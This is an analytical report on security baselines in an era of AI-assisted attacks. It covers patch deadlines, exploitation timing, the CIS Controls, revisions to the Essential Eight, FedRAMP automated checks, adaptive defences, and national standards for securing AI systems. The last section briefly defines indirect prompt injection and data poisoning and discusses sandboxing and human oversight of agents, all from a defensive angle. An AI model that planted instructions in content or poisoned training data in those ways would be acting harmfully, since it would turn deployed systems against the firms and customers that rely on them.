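A firm can't afford every defence, and it doesn't know which ones it will need. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that it can be rational to leave some weaknesses open until an attacker shows which ones matter. Their model, the iterated weakest link, works like this:

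1. The defender faces a number of threats and can buy a defence against each. It knows what the defences cost, but only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker.
2. The attacker knows the true costs and picks the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, which is the weakest link. The attacker goes ahead only if the attack pays.
3. The defender sees the attack and can block it in the next round. The attacker then turns to the next cheapest.

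In the worked example, the defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 threats. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker's expected cost is $15,000 for the cheapest attack, $16,000 for the next cheapest, and so on.

| Defender's uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if it can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
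|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender that can add defences later starts with three fewer than one that cannot, and suffers more attacks. It still earns a higher return on its security spending, 52.8% compared with 31.2%, because it wastes less money blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. A breach in this case does not necessarily mean the defender was incompetent.

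A defender that can buy defences only once and knows very little buys none, because it can't tell which are worth having. A baseline list should help this kind of firm most, because it shows which weaknesses attackers have used against others.

Faster attackers weaken the case for waiting to see which defences a firm needs, because they leave it less time to learn from the first attack. Suppose a small firm has four possible weaknesses, attackers would use only one of them, and each defence costs £5,000 a year. Buying all four defences for five years costs £100,000. If the firm waits, loses £25,000 in one attack and then buys the right defence, it spends at most £50,000. But if attackers use the weakness four times before the firm responds, losing it £25,000 each time, waiting costs up to £125,000.

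Cheaper attacks also make more threats worth defending against. In Böhme and Moore's example, 11 of the 25 attacks cost $25,000 or less, which is presumably why a defender with perfect knowledge buys 11 defences. If AI halved the cost of every attack, the most expensive would cost $19,500 and all 25 would be worth carrying out.

Defenders can use the same technology, however. In the model, waiting is useful only because attacks reveal information. A firm can get some of that information without suffering a real attack by running an AI agent against its own network, and then buy the defences it needs in advance. AI therefore favours testing early, because it makes real attacks a more expensive way to learn and simulated attacks a cheaper one.

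The case for waiting was also weaker for society than for the firm. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs and note that public policy may need to correct for the harm that insecurity does to others. If the firm loses its customers' records, much of the harm falls on the customers.

### Where blocked attackers go

A control can also move harm from one victim to another. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the card present rose sharply. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not its speed. Criminals who run networks of hijacked computers likewise concentrate on the most careless internet providers and move on when one cleans up.

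In a simple example, half of 100 similar firms have a control that always works, and a gang has time to rob ten firms a year. The gang robs ten of the 50 unprotected firms, so each has a 20% chance of being robbed that year. If one more firm adopts the control, its risk drops to zero, but the gang still robs ten firms, so all the risk that firm avoided shifts to the other 49 unprotected firms.

With AI agents, the gang might be able to rob all 50. If one more of them then adopted baseline controls, the number of victims would fall from 50 to 49, and nobody else would be robbed instead. Governments therefore have a better reason to subsidise these controls than they had when attackers were short of time.

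Displacement is another reason to be cautious about the 92% reduction in insurance claims among firms with Cyber Essentials. In the slow-gang example, insurers would see no claims from protected firms and ten from the others, so the control would look perfectly effective even though it prevented no robberies overall.

Some displacement will probably remain. A report by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026 found that people still chose the targets in documented AI attacks (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A ransomware gang also needs someone to negotiate with each victim, and may prefer victims who are likely to pay. But small firms can count less on being overlooked. Analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's expect AI to make small and mid-sized companies more worthwhile targets (reported in Poireault,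 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

### Days instead of machines

Similar arithmetic applies to delays in updating software. Suppose the software on a firm's public server has 12 serious flaws a year, and the firm takes the full 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows to fix each one. If attackers can use each flaw from the day the fix comes out, and the exposure windows don't overlap, the server is vulnerable on 168 days of the year. An attacker who checks on one random day has a 46% chance of finding it vulnerable. Fixing every flaw in three days lowers that chance to 10%, but an attacker whose agents check every day gets in either way.

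That last result is too pessimistic, because attackers often need time to work out how to exploit a flaw. A shorter deadline helps whenever it gets the firm to fix the flaw before attackers can exploit it, so its value depends largely on how long they take.

Recent measurements give very different answers:

- Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its exploitation, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week. It counted only 43 flaws. Of these, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user, which suits automated attacks.
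- CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication, 63% within a week and 85% within 30 days.
- Google's security company Mandiant estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the fix came out (Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026)). The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.
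- Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days across 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Nearly 47% took more than a year.

A few very early attacks can distort Mandiant's average. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, although prompt updates could have helped with nine of the ten. Heaton's median probably overstates how long attackers take, because he counts to the date on which CISA listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. His figures still show that old flaws remain dangerous.

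CrowdSec's figures are the most useful for judging deadlines because they show how exploitation builds up over time. However, the company sells security products, and its servers may not be typical. The last column of the table uses its data to estimate how often attackers would have started before each deadline.

| Rule | Time allowed for the most urgent fixes | Share of exploited flaws already under attack by then |
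|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | 14 days | 63–85% |
| Essential Eight (Australia, November 2023 version) | 48 hours for critical flaws in internet-facing services | 36–63% |
| BOD 26-04 (US federal agencies) | 3 days | 36–63% |

The figures overstate the danger to any one organisation, because an attack somewhere in the world may not reach it. They overstate it less when attackers can try everyone at once. The column also covers only exploited flaws, which are a minority. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while August alone brought 10,740 disclosures (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

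Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using flaws that already have a fix. The fix can help them, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the vendor changed. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to speed up this comparison. If so, firms have less time to install an update before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw.

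The evidence is mixed on whether AI has already shortened the time defenders have to fix flaws. Rapid7 found AI in operational use in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and its head of intelligence says the surge in AI-driven discovery of flaws hasn't led to a similar surge in exploitation. But his data stop in September, when the rise in AI-driven attacks was just beginning.

Many organisations miss these deadlines by a wide margin. Using data from February 2026, Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to fix others (Poireault). A 14-day rule would be a big improvement if organisations followed it, even if 14 days is too slow for the worst flaws.

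### How the American directive sets deadlines

Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, replaces uniform deadlines with four questions: whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether the attacker would gain total or partial control.

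If the answers all point to the greatest risk, the agency has three days to patch the flaw. It has 14 or 60 days for other flaws, as VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* explains, and the least risky can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Civilian federal agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026.

The same date applies to cloud services sold to the government through its approval programme, FedRAMP, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) tells providers to assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that an attacker can automate the exploitation of any flaw. That default is sensible now that agents can work out many of the steps. FedRAMP also stresses that the deadlines are maximums and providers should act much faster.

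The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It worries that other organisations will mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow. An agency may also struggle to answer the questions, since reliable information on whether an attacker can automate an exploit isn't always available.

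### When exploitation comes first

A flaw qualifies for the three-day deadline only if it is in CISA's catalogue, which means attackers have already used it against someone. Until CISA lists it, the flaw has a longer deadline, however dangerous it is. Wiley Rein points out that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or with flaws that have no fix.

Installing an update also doesn't remove an intruder who got in beforehand. Someone who breaks into a server on Monday may create an administrator account before the agency updates the server on Wednesday. The agency meets its deadline, but the intruder can still log in. ARTEX users have sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, so even a same-day update can come too late.

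CISA's directive deals with this by requiring a check for signs of compromise whenever the three-day deadline applies. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended steps, with times counted from the moment CISA lists the flaw:

1. Within two hours, find out whether the agency has affected systems that need the check.
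2. Within 24 hours, save the contents of the systems' memory and other evidence, then install the update. Saving comes first because the evidence in memory disappears when a computer is switched off.
3. Also within 24 hours, begin to contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems and stolen data.
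5. By 72 hours, report what happened and what to do next.

A large agency may be able to check whether anyone exploited a flaw before it was fixed, but a firm of 15 people almost certainly couldn't. Cyber Essentials doesn't require this check, so a certified firm could fix a flaw on the thirteenth day and never learn that someone had exploited it on the second.

A deadline for installing a fix does nothing if no fix is available. CISA's alert on the attack frameworks advises organisations that can't patch immediately to consider removing the system or protecting it in some other way.

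### The cost of haste

Updates sometimes break things, and a firm that has three days to install one has less time to test it. In November 2026 several large American organisations had serious outages within a week. McAfee (2026) relays a journalist's list in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*: Microsoft on 12 November, a nationwide grounding of flights on the 13th, several banks on the 16th, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network on the 17th.

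The NSA's outage has the clearest link to patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and several other sources traced it to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers anonymously sourced reports that banks also blamed outages on hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found.

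At a congressional hearing on 18 November, officials repeatedly named patching as a cause of the outages, but only members of Congress linked the patches to flaws found by AI (Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Clayton described the incidents as unrelated to one another, and officials said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. It is therefore reasonable to blame patching for at least one of the outages, but AI's role and the cause of the other outages are less certain.

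Installing more updates raises the risk of an outage. If each update has a 1% chance of causing one, a firm that installs 120 a year has about a 70% chance of at least one outage that year. Doubling the number of updates raises that to 91%. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports former security officials' warning that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if staff aren't careful. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but called the pace vital.

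Whether it is worth installing an update before testing it depends on the system. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £50,000, so skipping the tests costs £500 on average. Testing removes this risk but takes three days, and a break-in would cost £500,000.

| System | Chance of a break-in during three days of testing | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
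|---|---|---|---|
| Public server that AI agents are searching for | 1% | £5,000 | Install now |
| Public server that few attackers would find | 0.1% | £500 | Either |
| Computer that outsiders can't reach | 0.01% | £50 | Test first |

A uniform 14-day rule lets the firm leave the first system exposed for too long, and it may push staff to rush the third when they could be working on the first. CISA's questions about exposure and exploitation are a better way to tell the three systems apart, though someone has to know the answers for each one. An agency that needs more time to test can also take the system off the internet, which may give it a later deadline under the directive.

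## Whether lists can be revised and tested fast enough

CISA's directive replaced a rule that had stopped working well. Others who write security lists can do the same, but they need to do it quickly and find out whether the new rule works better.

### A list built from attack data

The Center for Internet Security, which publishes the CIS Controls, checks its list against what attackers do. CIS calls its method the Community Defense Model, and it works like this:

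1. Analysts use industry threat reports to choose the five most common types of attack. In version 2.0 these were malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders and targeted intrusions.
2. For each type, they list the techniques attackers use, taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.
3. They record which of the list's safeguards defend against each technique.
4. They work out what share of the techniques the safeguards cover.

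CIS (2021) released version 2.0 in September 2021, when the list had 153 safeguards, 56 of them in the basic set meant for every organisation.

| Techniques counted | Covered by the basic set | Covered by all 153 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Those used in the five attack types | 77% | 91% |
| Those used in ransomware attacks | 78% | 92% |
| The whole ATT&CK catalogue | 74% | 86% |

The basic set contains just over a third of the safeguards but covers most of the techniques. This coverage is theoretical, though, and the scoring gives a rare technique the same weight as one that appears in nearly every attack. Broad safeguards also score well. The highest scorer, "Establish and Maintain a Secure Configuration Process", could stop many techniques or very few, depending on the settings a firm chooses.

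The same coverage can also give very different levels of protection, depending on how many techniques the attacker can try. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, and the attacker needs one working technique at each. Assume that safeguards cover techniques at random, always stop the ones they cover, and never stop the others.

| Techniques the attacker can try at each stage | Chance of success against 77% coverage | Against 91% coverage |
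|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | Under 0.001% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 68% | 8% |

The 97 safeguards beyond the basic set matter most against an attacker that adapts. An AI agent with ten techniques per stage usually gets past the basic set but rarely gets past the full one. A fixed script with one technique per stage almost never gets past the basic set, so the extra safeguards seem to add little against it.

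Real coverage isn't random. A guest writer for the security company Tripwire notes that some techniques have no matching safeguard and some have no known mitigation. If most of these techniques belong to one stage of an attack, the firm has to stop the attacker at another stage.

The data are also old. CIS (2021) drew on Verizon's 2020 breach report and a version of ATT&CK from the same period. In *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), CIS promises to release a version 3.0 that year, which will show at what point in an attack each safeguard stops the intruder. That should help firms see which stages they have left open, though it will still only map safeguards to attack stages without testing them.

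### Australia's moving target

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that publishes the Essential Eight, says it often uses penetration tests and assessments of how organisations apply the controls, along with threat intelligence, when it updates the list (ASD, 2023). This gives ASD better evidence to work from, because a penetration test, unlike a mapping, can show that a control fails in practice.

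In November 2023 the agency made the list harder to meet. After assessing how quickly attackers exploit flaws, ASD (2023) put more emphasis on the most urgent updates and began to require phishing-resistant multifactor authentication at Maturity Level 2, the middle of the list's three levels. Australian government bodies then seemed to get worse at security.

| Year | Government bodies at Level 2 overall | Requirements |
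|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25% | Old |
| 2024 | 15% | Harder |
| 2025 | 22% | Harder |

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) reports the fall, and its *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports the partial recovery. For multifactor authentication alone, the share at Level 2 dropped from 54% to 23%, according to TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change*. It is very unlikely that about a third of government bodies switched the control off. Because a body must reach Level 2 on all eight measures to reach it overall, this drop alone limited the overall share to at most 23%.

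The rise from 15% to 22% is a fairer comparison, because the requirements stayed much the same. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that the controls and levels have not changed structurally since November 2023, although ASD had described the model as "updated annually". ASD could compare one year with the next only because it had left the list largely unchanged while attackers' methods changed.

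ASD now plans to replace the list, and in June 2026 it opened a consultation on a series called Essentials, starting with ordinary office systems (ASD, 2026). Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at the agency's cyber security centre, told iTnews that harder requirements had made organisations look as if they were going backwards (*ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*). The new series will put more weight on outcomes and separate the controls that respond to new threats from the fixed levels.

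ASD expects to add advice to Essentials without redesigning it or "creating regulatory impacts", according to techpartner.news' *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* (2026). It will be difficult to do this and still get the advice adopted promptly. Requiring government bodies to follow it would have a regulatory impact, but many will probably put it off if it is optional.

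A simpler way to keep results comparable is to score everyone against both the old and new requirements in the year of a change. If ASD had found in 2024 that, say, 28% met the old requirements and 15% met the new ones, readers could easily have seen that security had improved while the standard rose. Britain has the same problem with Cyber Essentials. If more firms fail after the stricter marking rules of April 2026, that won't mean they have become more careless.

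### How old the rules are

Attackers were abusing ARTEX within about three months of its release. Widely used lists change much more slowly than that.

| List | Recent versions | Time between the last two shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | January 2022, April 2023, April 2025, April 2026 | 1 year |
| PCI DSS | May 2018, March 2022, June 2024 | 2 years 3 months |
| ISO 27001 | 2005, 2013, 2022 | 9 years |
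| NIST SP 800-53 (the US catalogue of controls) | April 2013 and September 2020, with smaller releases in November 2023 and August 2025 | 1 year 9 months |
| ARTEX, for comparison | Released July 2026 (the FBI's date), withdrawn October 2026 | About 3 months |

The delay continues after a new version comes out. Many of the requirements that PCI DSS introduced in 2022 weren't compulsory until the end of March 2025, and the 2024 version only clarified the 2022 one. Firms certified to ISO 27001 had until the end of October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so as late as that month a firm could hold a valid certificate against a 12-year-old text. Even with Cyber Essentials, a firm that certified under the old rules in early April 2026 can show customers that certificate until April 2027.

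None of these bodies could have revised its list in the three months between ARTEX's release and its withdrawal. They mostly didn't need to, because the attackers used familiar weaknesses. Cyber Essentials wouldn't have helped with some weaknesses, such as flaws in a firm's own website, because they were outside its scope. Faster revision would have helped with those only if it had also widened the scope.

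How quickly a requirement goes out of date depends largely on whether it contains a number or relies on a particular technology. The 14-day limit for urgent updates is out of date because most of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked now starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec). "Use multifactor authentication" also became outdated as attackers learned to steal login codes through fake websites, so Australia had to specify a kind that resists this.

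Other requirements have hardly aged because they don't rely on predicting what the attacker will try. Removing unused accounts was good advice 20 years ago, and it works against an AI agent for the same reason it worked against a person. The same is true of changing default passwords, keeping private systems off the internet, limiting what each account can reach and keeping a backup that an intruder can't delete.

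List writers could therefore leave most of a list unchanged for years and keep the numbers in a short annex that they review every few months. CISA's patching directive already works something like this. An agency's duties change whenever CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue, without anyone rewriting the directive.

### Checking all year

An up-to-date list still does little good if nobody notices when a control stops working. FedRAMP, the American government's approval programme for cloud services, is trying to replace periodic paperwork with automatic checks through FedRAMP 20x, which it announced in March 2025.

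Under the older system, a provider writes a long account of how it meets controls from NIST SP 800-53, often hundreds of them, and an independent assessor reviews a portion each year. Under 20x, the provider shows that it achieves a shorter set of results, called Key Security Indicators, one of which concerns phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. Software gathers as much of the evidence as possible, in a format that a government agency's software can read, and continues to do so after approval.

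FedRAMP began its trial with low-risk services in 2025, approved the first of them within months, and then extended the trial to services that handle more sensitive information. The early results show that automated evidence can get a service approved quickly, but the first trials were too small and too recent to show whether approved services are harder to break into. Providers that volunteer for such a trial also probably have better security than most.

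Still, there is good reason to expect continuous checks to help. If a firm has 500 servers, and a control lapses on each one about once every five years because someone changes a setting and forgets to change it back, the firm will have about 100 lapses a year.

| How often the firm checks | Time to repair | Servers without the control on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Immediate | 50 |
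| Every night | Immediate | Fewer than 1 |
| Every night | One week | 2 |

Nightly checks remove nearly all the gaps. Once checks are nightly, how quickly staff make repairs matters far more than how often the checks run.

Automatic checks can also repeat the same mistake every night. If a provider's test confirms that all employees use multifactor authentication but doesn't check the accounts that programs use, it will keep passing while those accounts stay exposed. An assessor who used to examine a sample of servers should now spend much of that time examining the tests.

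### Turning audit results into a map of attacks

Checking more often also produces more results than people can read. *Cyber Risk Intelligence and Security Posture (CRISP)* (Kaden, 2026), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, describes a tool for large organisations that follow the US Defense Department's detailed configuration guides. One round of assessment at such an organisation can produce more than 300,000 findings, which staff usually sort by severity. Sorting them this way satisfies an auditor but doesn't show which attacks the failures make easier.

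CRISP matches each finding to a NIST control, and then matches that control to an ATT&CK technique. It then compares the organisation's weaknesses with the known habits of more than 140 hacking groups. It can also simulate routes an attacker might take and show how a repair would affect those routes.

In Kaden's tests, the tool processed more than 300,000 findings in under five minutes and reduced them to fewer than 200 techniques. Kaden also evaluated the results qualitatively and found them clear and actionable for executives, managers and analysts.

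The speed is useful, but the 99.94% reduction is less impressive than it sounds because ATT&CK has only a couple of hundred techniques. Any tool that sorted findings by technique would get a similar figure, even if it sorted them badly. The matching also takes two steps, and an error in either puts a finding under the wrong technique. Neither result shows that security teams using CRISP choose better repairs or suffer fewer break-ins.

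An organisation could test that fairly cheaply by using CRISP before its next simulated attack to predict which techniques would succeed, then comparing the prediction with what the testers managed to do. The map wouldn't be worth much unless its prediction was better than the old ranking by severity. If it was, the organisation would be getting useful intelligence from an audit it had to carry out anyway.

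### Controls that change with the threat

All of these methods leave the controls the same from one hour to the next. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal from October, suggests dividing controls into two classes. *Foundational* controls are always on, and include secure settings, backups, account management and basic barriers between parts of the network. *Elastic* controls get stronger or weaker as the evidence changes, and include detailed logging, extra login checks, decoy files and temporary restrictions on network traffic.

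Ghanem's subject is operational technology, the computers that run machinery. A factory can't use its strictest controls all the time, because they slow down maintenance and can stop production. His system adjusts them in a loop:

1. Software keeps an estimate, called a belief, of how likely it is that each part of the plant is compromised. An odd login raises the estimate a little, and raises it more if the same computer then starts engineering software it has never run before.
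2. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator) proposes an action based on that belief. It weighs the reduction in risk against disruption, false alarms and the cost of changing things too often.
3. A separate safety check compares the proposal with fixed rules. If the action breaks one, the system falls back on something harmless, such as extra passive monitoring.
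4. The system observes what happens and updates its estimate.

He tested this only in simulation, on a manufacturer with 120 employees and 74 devices. The attackers tried to get from a phishing email to the controllers that run the machines. The table gives his results across 1,000 attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that affected production | Average time to detect | Average time to contain | False alarms a day |
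|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 24.7% | 196 minutes | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Stronger fixed controls | 13.1% | 134 minutes | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Controls that change at set thresholds | 7.1% | 86 minutes | 145 minutes | 22 |
| Ghanem's system | 3.3% | 51 minutes | 90 minutes | 11 |

Ghanem's system did best, but stronger fixed monitoring achieved just over half of the total improvement without adapting. A factory that has only its existing controls should probably start with stronger fixed monitoring.

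The simulation assumes that the sensors are reliable and that the policy was trained on attacks like those it later faces. Ghanem lists attackers who adapt to the adaptive defence as an unsolved problem, and these are the attackers most likely to defeat it. For example, an intruder might deliberately set off false alarms until staff made the system less sensitive.

He is more convincing when he warns that a fixed threshold shows attackers how far they can go. For firms that rely on slowing down password guesses, Cyber Essentials publishes a limit of ten guesses every five minutes. An agent can therefore make 2,880 guesses a day at one account without exceeding the limit.

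Elastic controls would be awkward to audit, because the right setting may change from one day to the next. But Ghanem wants each permitted action defined in advance, including who must approve it, how long it may last and how to undo it, and a record kept each time the system takes that action. A baseline list could require those definitions and records, and an auditor could check them.

### How far to let the software act

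The NCSC is interested in automated defence but cautious about it. In its September 2026 blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that "all defensive problems are political problems", while attackers' problems are technical. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender who wants to disconnect a server may need the agreement of everyone who uses it, and AI doesn't make that agreement much easier to get.

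Mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. If an attacking agent fails nine times out of ten, its owner loses a little money. Ghanem's system raised 11 false alarms a day, and if each one had automatically cut off part of the factory for half an hour, the affected parts would have lost a total of five and a half hours of work every day. Ghanem therefore keeps people in charge of disruptive actions.

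The agency's own programme, described in NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), aims to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks across Britain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists the programme's requirements, starting with AI reliable and explainable enough to use confidently on live systems at scale. The NCSC presumably thinks such AI isn't available yet, since it lists it as a requirement.

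This caution applies mainly to software that changes systems rather than software that only inspects them. A nightly check that reads settings and reports missing updates can make a mistake without interrupting anyone's work, so a firm has little reason to wait for the technology to mature before using it.

For AI agents in general, the NCSC distinguishes between systems that need human approval before each action, systems that people watch and can interrupt, and systems that run without review. It recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses, backed by technical limits and a named person or group responsible for what the agent does (DIGIT).

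If the only person who can approve disconnecting a server is asleep, a fast intruder may finish before anyone responds. A firm could let its software record suspicious sessions and require a second login at any hour without approval, since both are easy to undo. The firm also needs someone on call overnight who can approve any action that would stop production.

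## National baselines for securing AI systems

A firm that uses AI agents, whether to watch its network or to answer customers' emails, also has to stop attackers from turning those agents against it. Ordinary security checklists only partly cover this, so several governments have published separate baselines for AI systems since 2024. All those described here are voluntary, and two of the American ones are still drafts.

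### A British code that became a European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025 because it thought AI needed its own code to address risks that ordinary software doesn't face. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content the model reads.

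The government meant the Code to become the basis of a global standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published a first version in April 2025 and a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. DSIT promises in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to update the British Code to match, and the trade association techUK said in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected this to happen "soon". A firm starting now should probably work from the ETSI standard.

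The standard has 13 principles, covering an AI system from design to disposal, and 72 numbered provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. Several of the recommendations are very important for defending against adaptive attackers.

| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| Test the system before release and before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
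| Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of attack |
| Analyse threats, including when settings change | Review the analysis regularly |
| Provide security updates where possible | Test again after a major update |

An operator could therefore have its own staff test a system once, keep logs that nobody reads, and still conform. Target's alarms worked in 2013, but they didn't help because nobody acted on them.

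Most provisions state a result and leave the method open, though a few are specific. For example, developers who share parts of a model must publish a cryptographic hash of each part, which shows whether anyone has changed the file. The standard sets no deadline for urgent updates comparable to the 14 days in Cyber Essentials. ETSI has a separate document on how to assess conformance.

### NIST's unfinished drafts

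NIST's main contribution is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, drafted by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). It gives each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each of three jobs: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them.

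The part of the draft on resisting AI-enabled attacks contains few new measures. Many of its entries read "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning the researchers found nothing specific to AI. All five outcomes on managing identities, logins and permissions have this entry. The draft appeared nine months before the rise in attacks that NCSC describes. Its reliance on standard practices is consistent with CISA's later claim that the attack frameworks introduce no new techniques.

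The priorities do differ between the jobs, as these examples show.

| Outcome | Priority for securing AI systems | Priority for resisting AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Handle reports of vulnerabilities | 3 | 1 |
| Choose and track responses to risks | 3 | 1 |
| Learn from security tests and exercises | 3 | 2 |
| Limit each account's permissions | 1 | 1 |
| Keep an inventory of data | 1 | 3 |

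The first row makes sense, because an attacker with AI agents can exploit a reported flaw quickly and in many places. Megas and colleagues also warn that organisations may need to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than their old policies allowed. But they don't say how fast, so an assessor would have no clear basis for failing a firm that took three weeks. CISA's directive gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, which is much easier to check.

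NIST planned to publish a fuller draft for comment in 2026. In November, it was still reviewing comments, according to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's second project will probably be more prescriptive. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from an existing baseline. NIST plans five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It had hoped to publish the first draft for comment around the end of 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offers only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive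 AI. The overlays for agents, which would be most relevant to prompt injection, have not progressed beyond the concept paper.

The NIST (2026) outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate baseline of ordinary controls, though NIST invites reviewers to suggest alternatives. This assumption is reasonable for a government department, since an attacker who can log in as an administrator has no need to trick the AI, but it is much less realistic for a small firm that has bought a chatbot. NIST also lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a customer learns little from an organisation's claim that it follows the overlays.

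### Data, Singapore and AI agents

In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published *AI Data Security*, which covers the data organisations use to train and run AI systems. It deals with untrustworthy data sources, maliciously altered data, and training data that gradually stops resembling the data the system receives in use. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, encrypting it, and using digital signatures to detect changes.

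A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its owner signed it, but not that the file was harmless to begin with. It also does little to protect a system that reads emails from strangers, because a hostile email can arrive exactly as its sender wrote it.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, along with a longer companion guide to practical measures. Like the ETSI standard, the guidelines cover a system from planning to disposal. A year later the agency began consulting on an addendum about AI agents.

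In May 2026, the US agencies CISA and the NSA joined agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls this the first guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the five countries' intelligence alliance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), describes agents as able to automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work. Answering strangers' emails with access to confidential records is not low-risk, even if the work is repetitive.

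More guidance followed within months. In August the NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment), human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In October NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent goes wrong, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Australia's ASD has published guidance on the harness, or scaffolding, around a model.

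| Document | Binding? | Style | Does it require testing by an adaptive attacker? | Versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's Code | Voluntary | Principles, mostly outcome-based | No | January 2025, with an update promised |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Mostly outcome-based, with some specific measures | No; it requires testing but doesn't say how | April and December 2025 |
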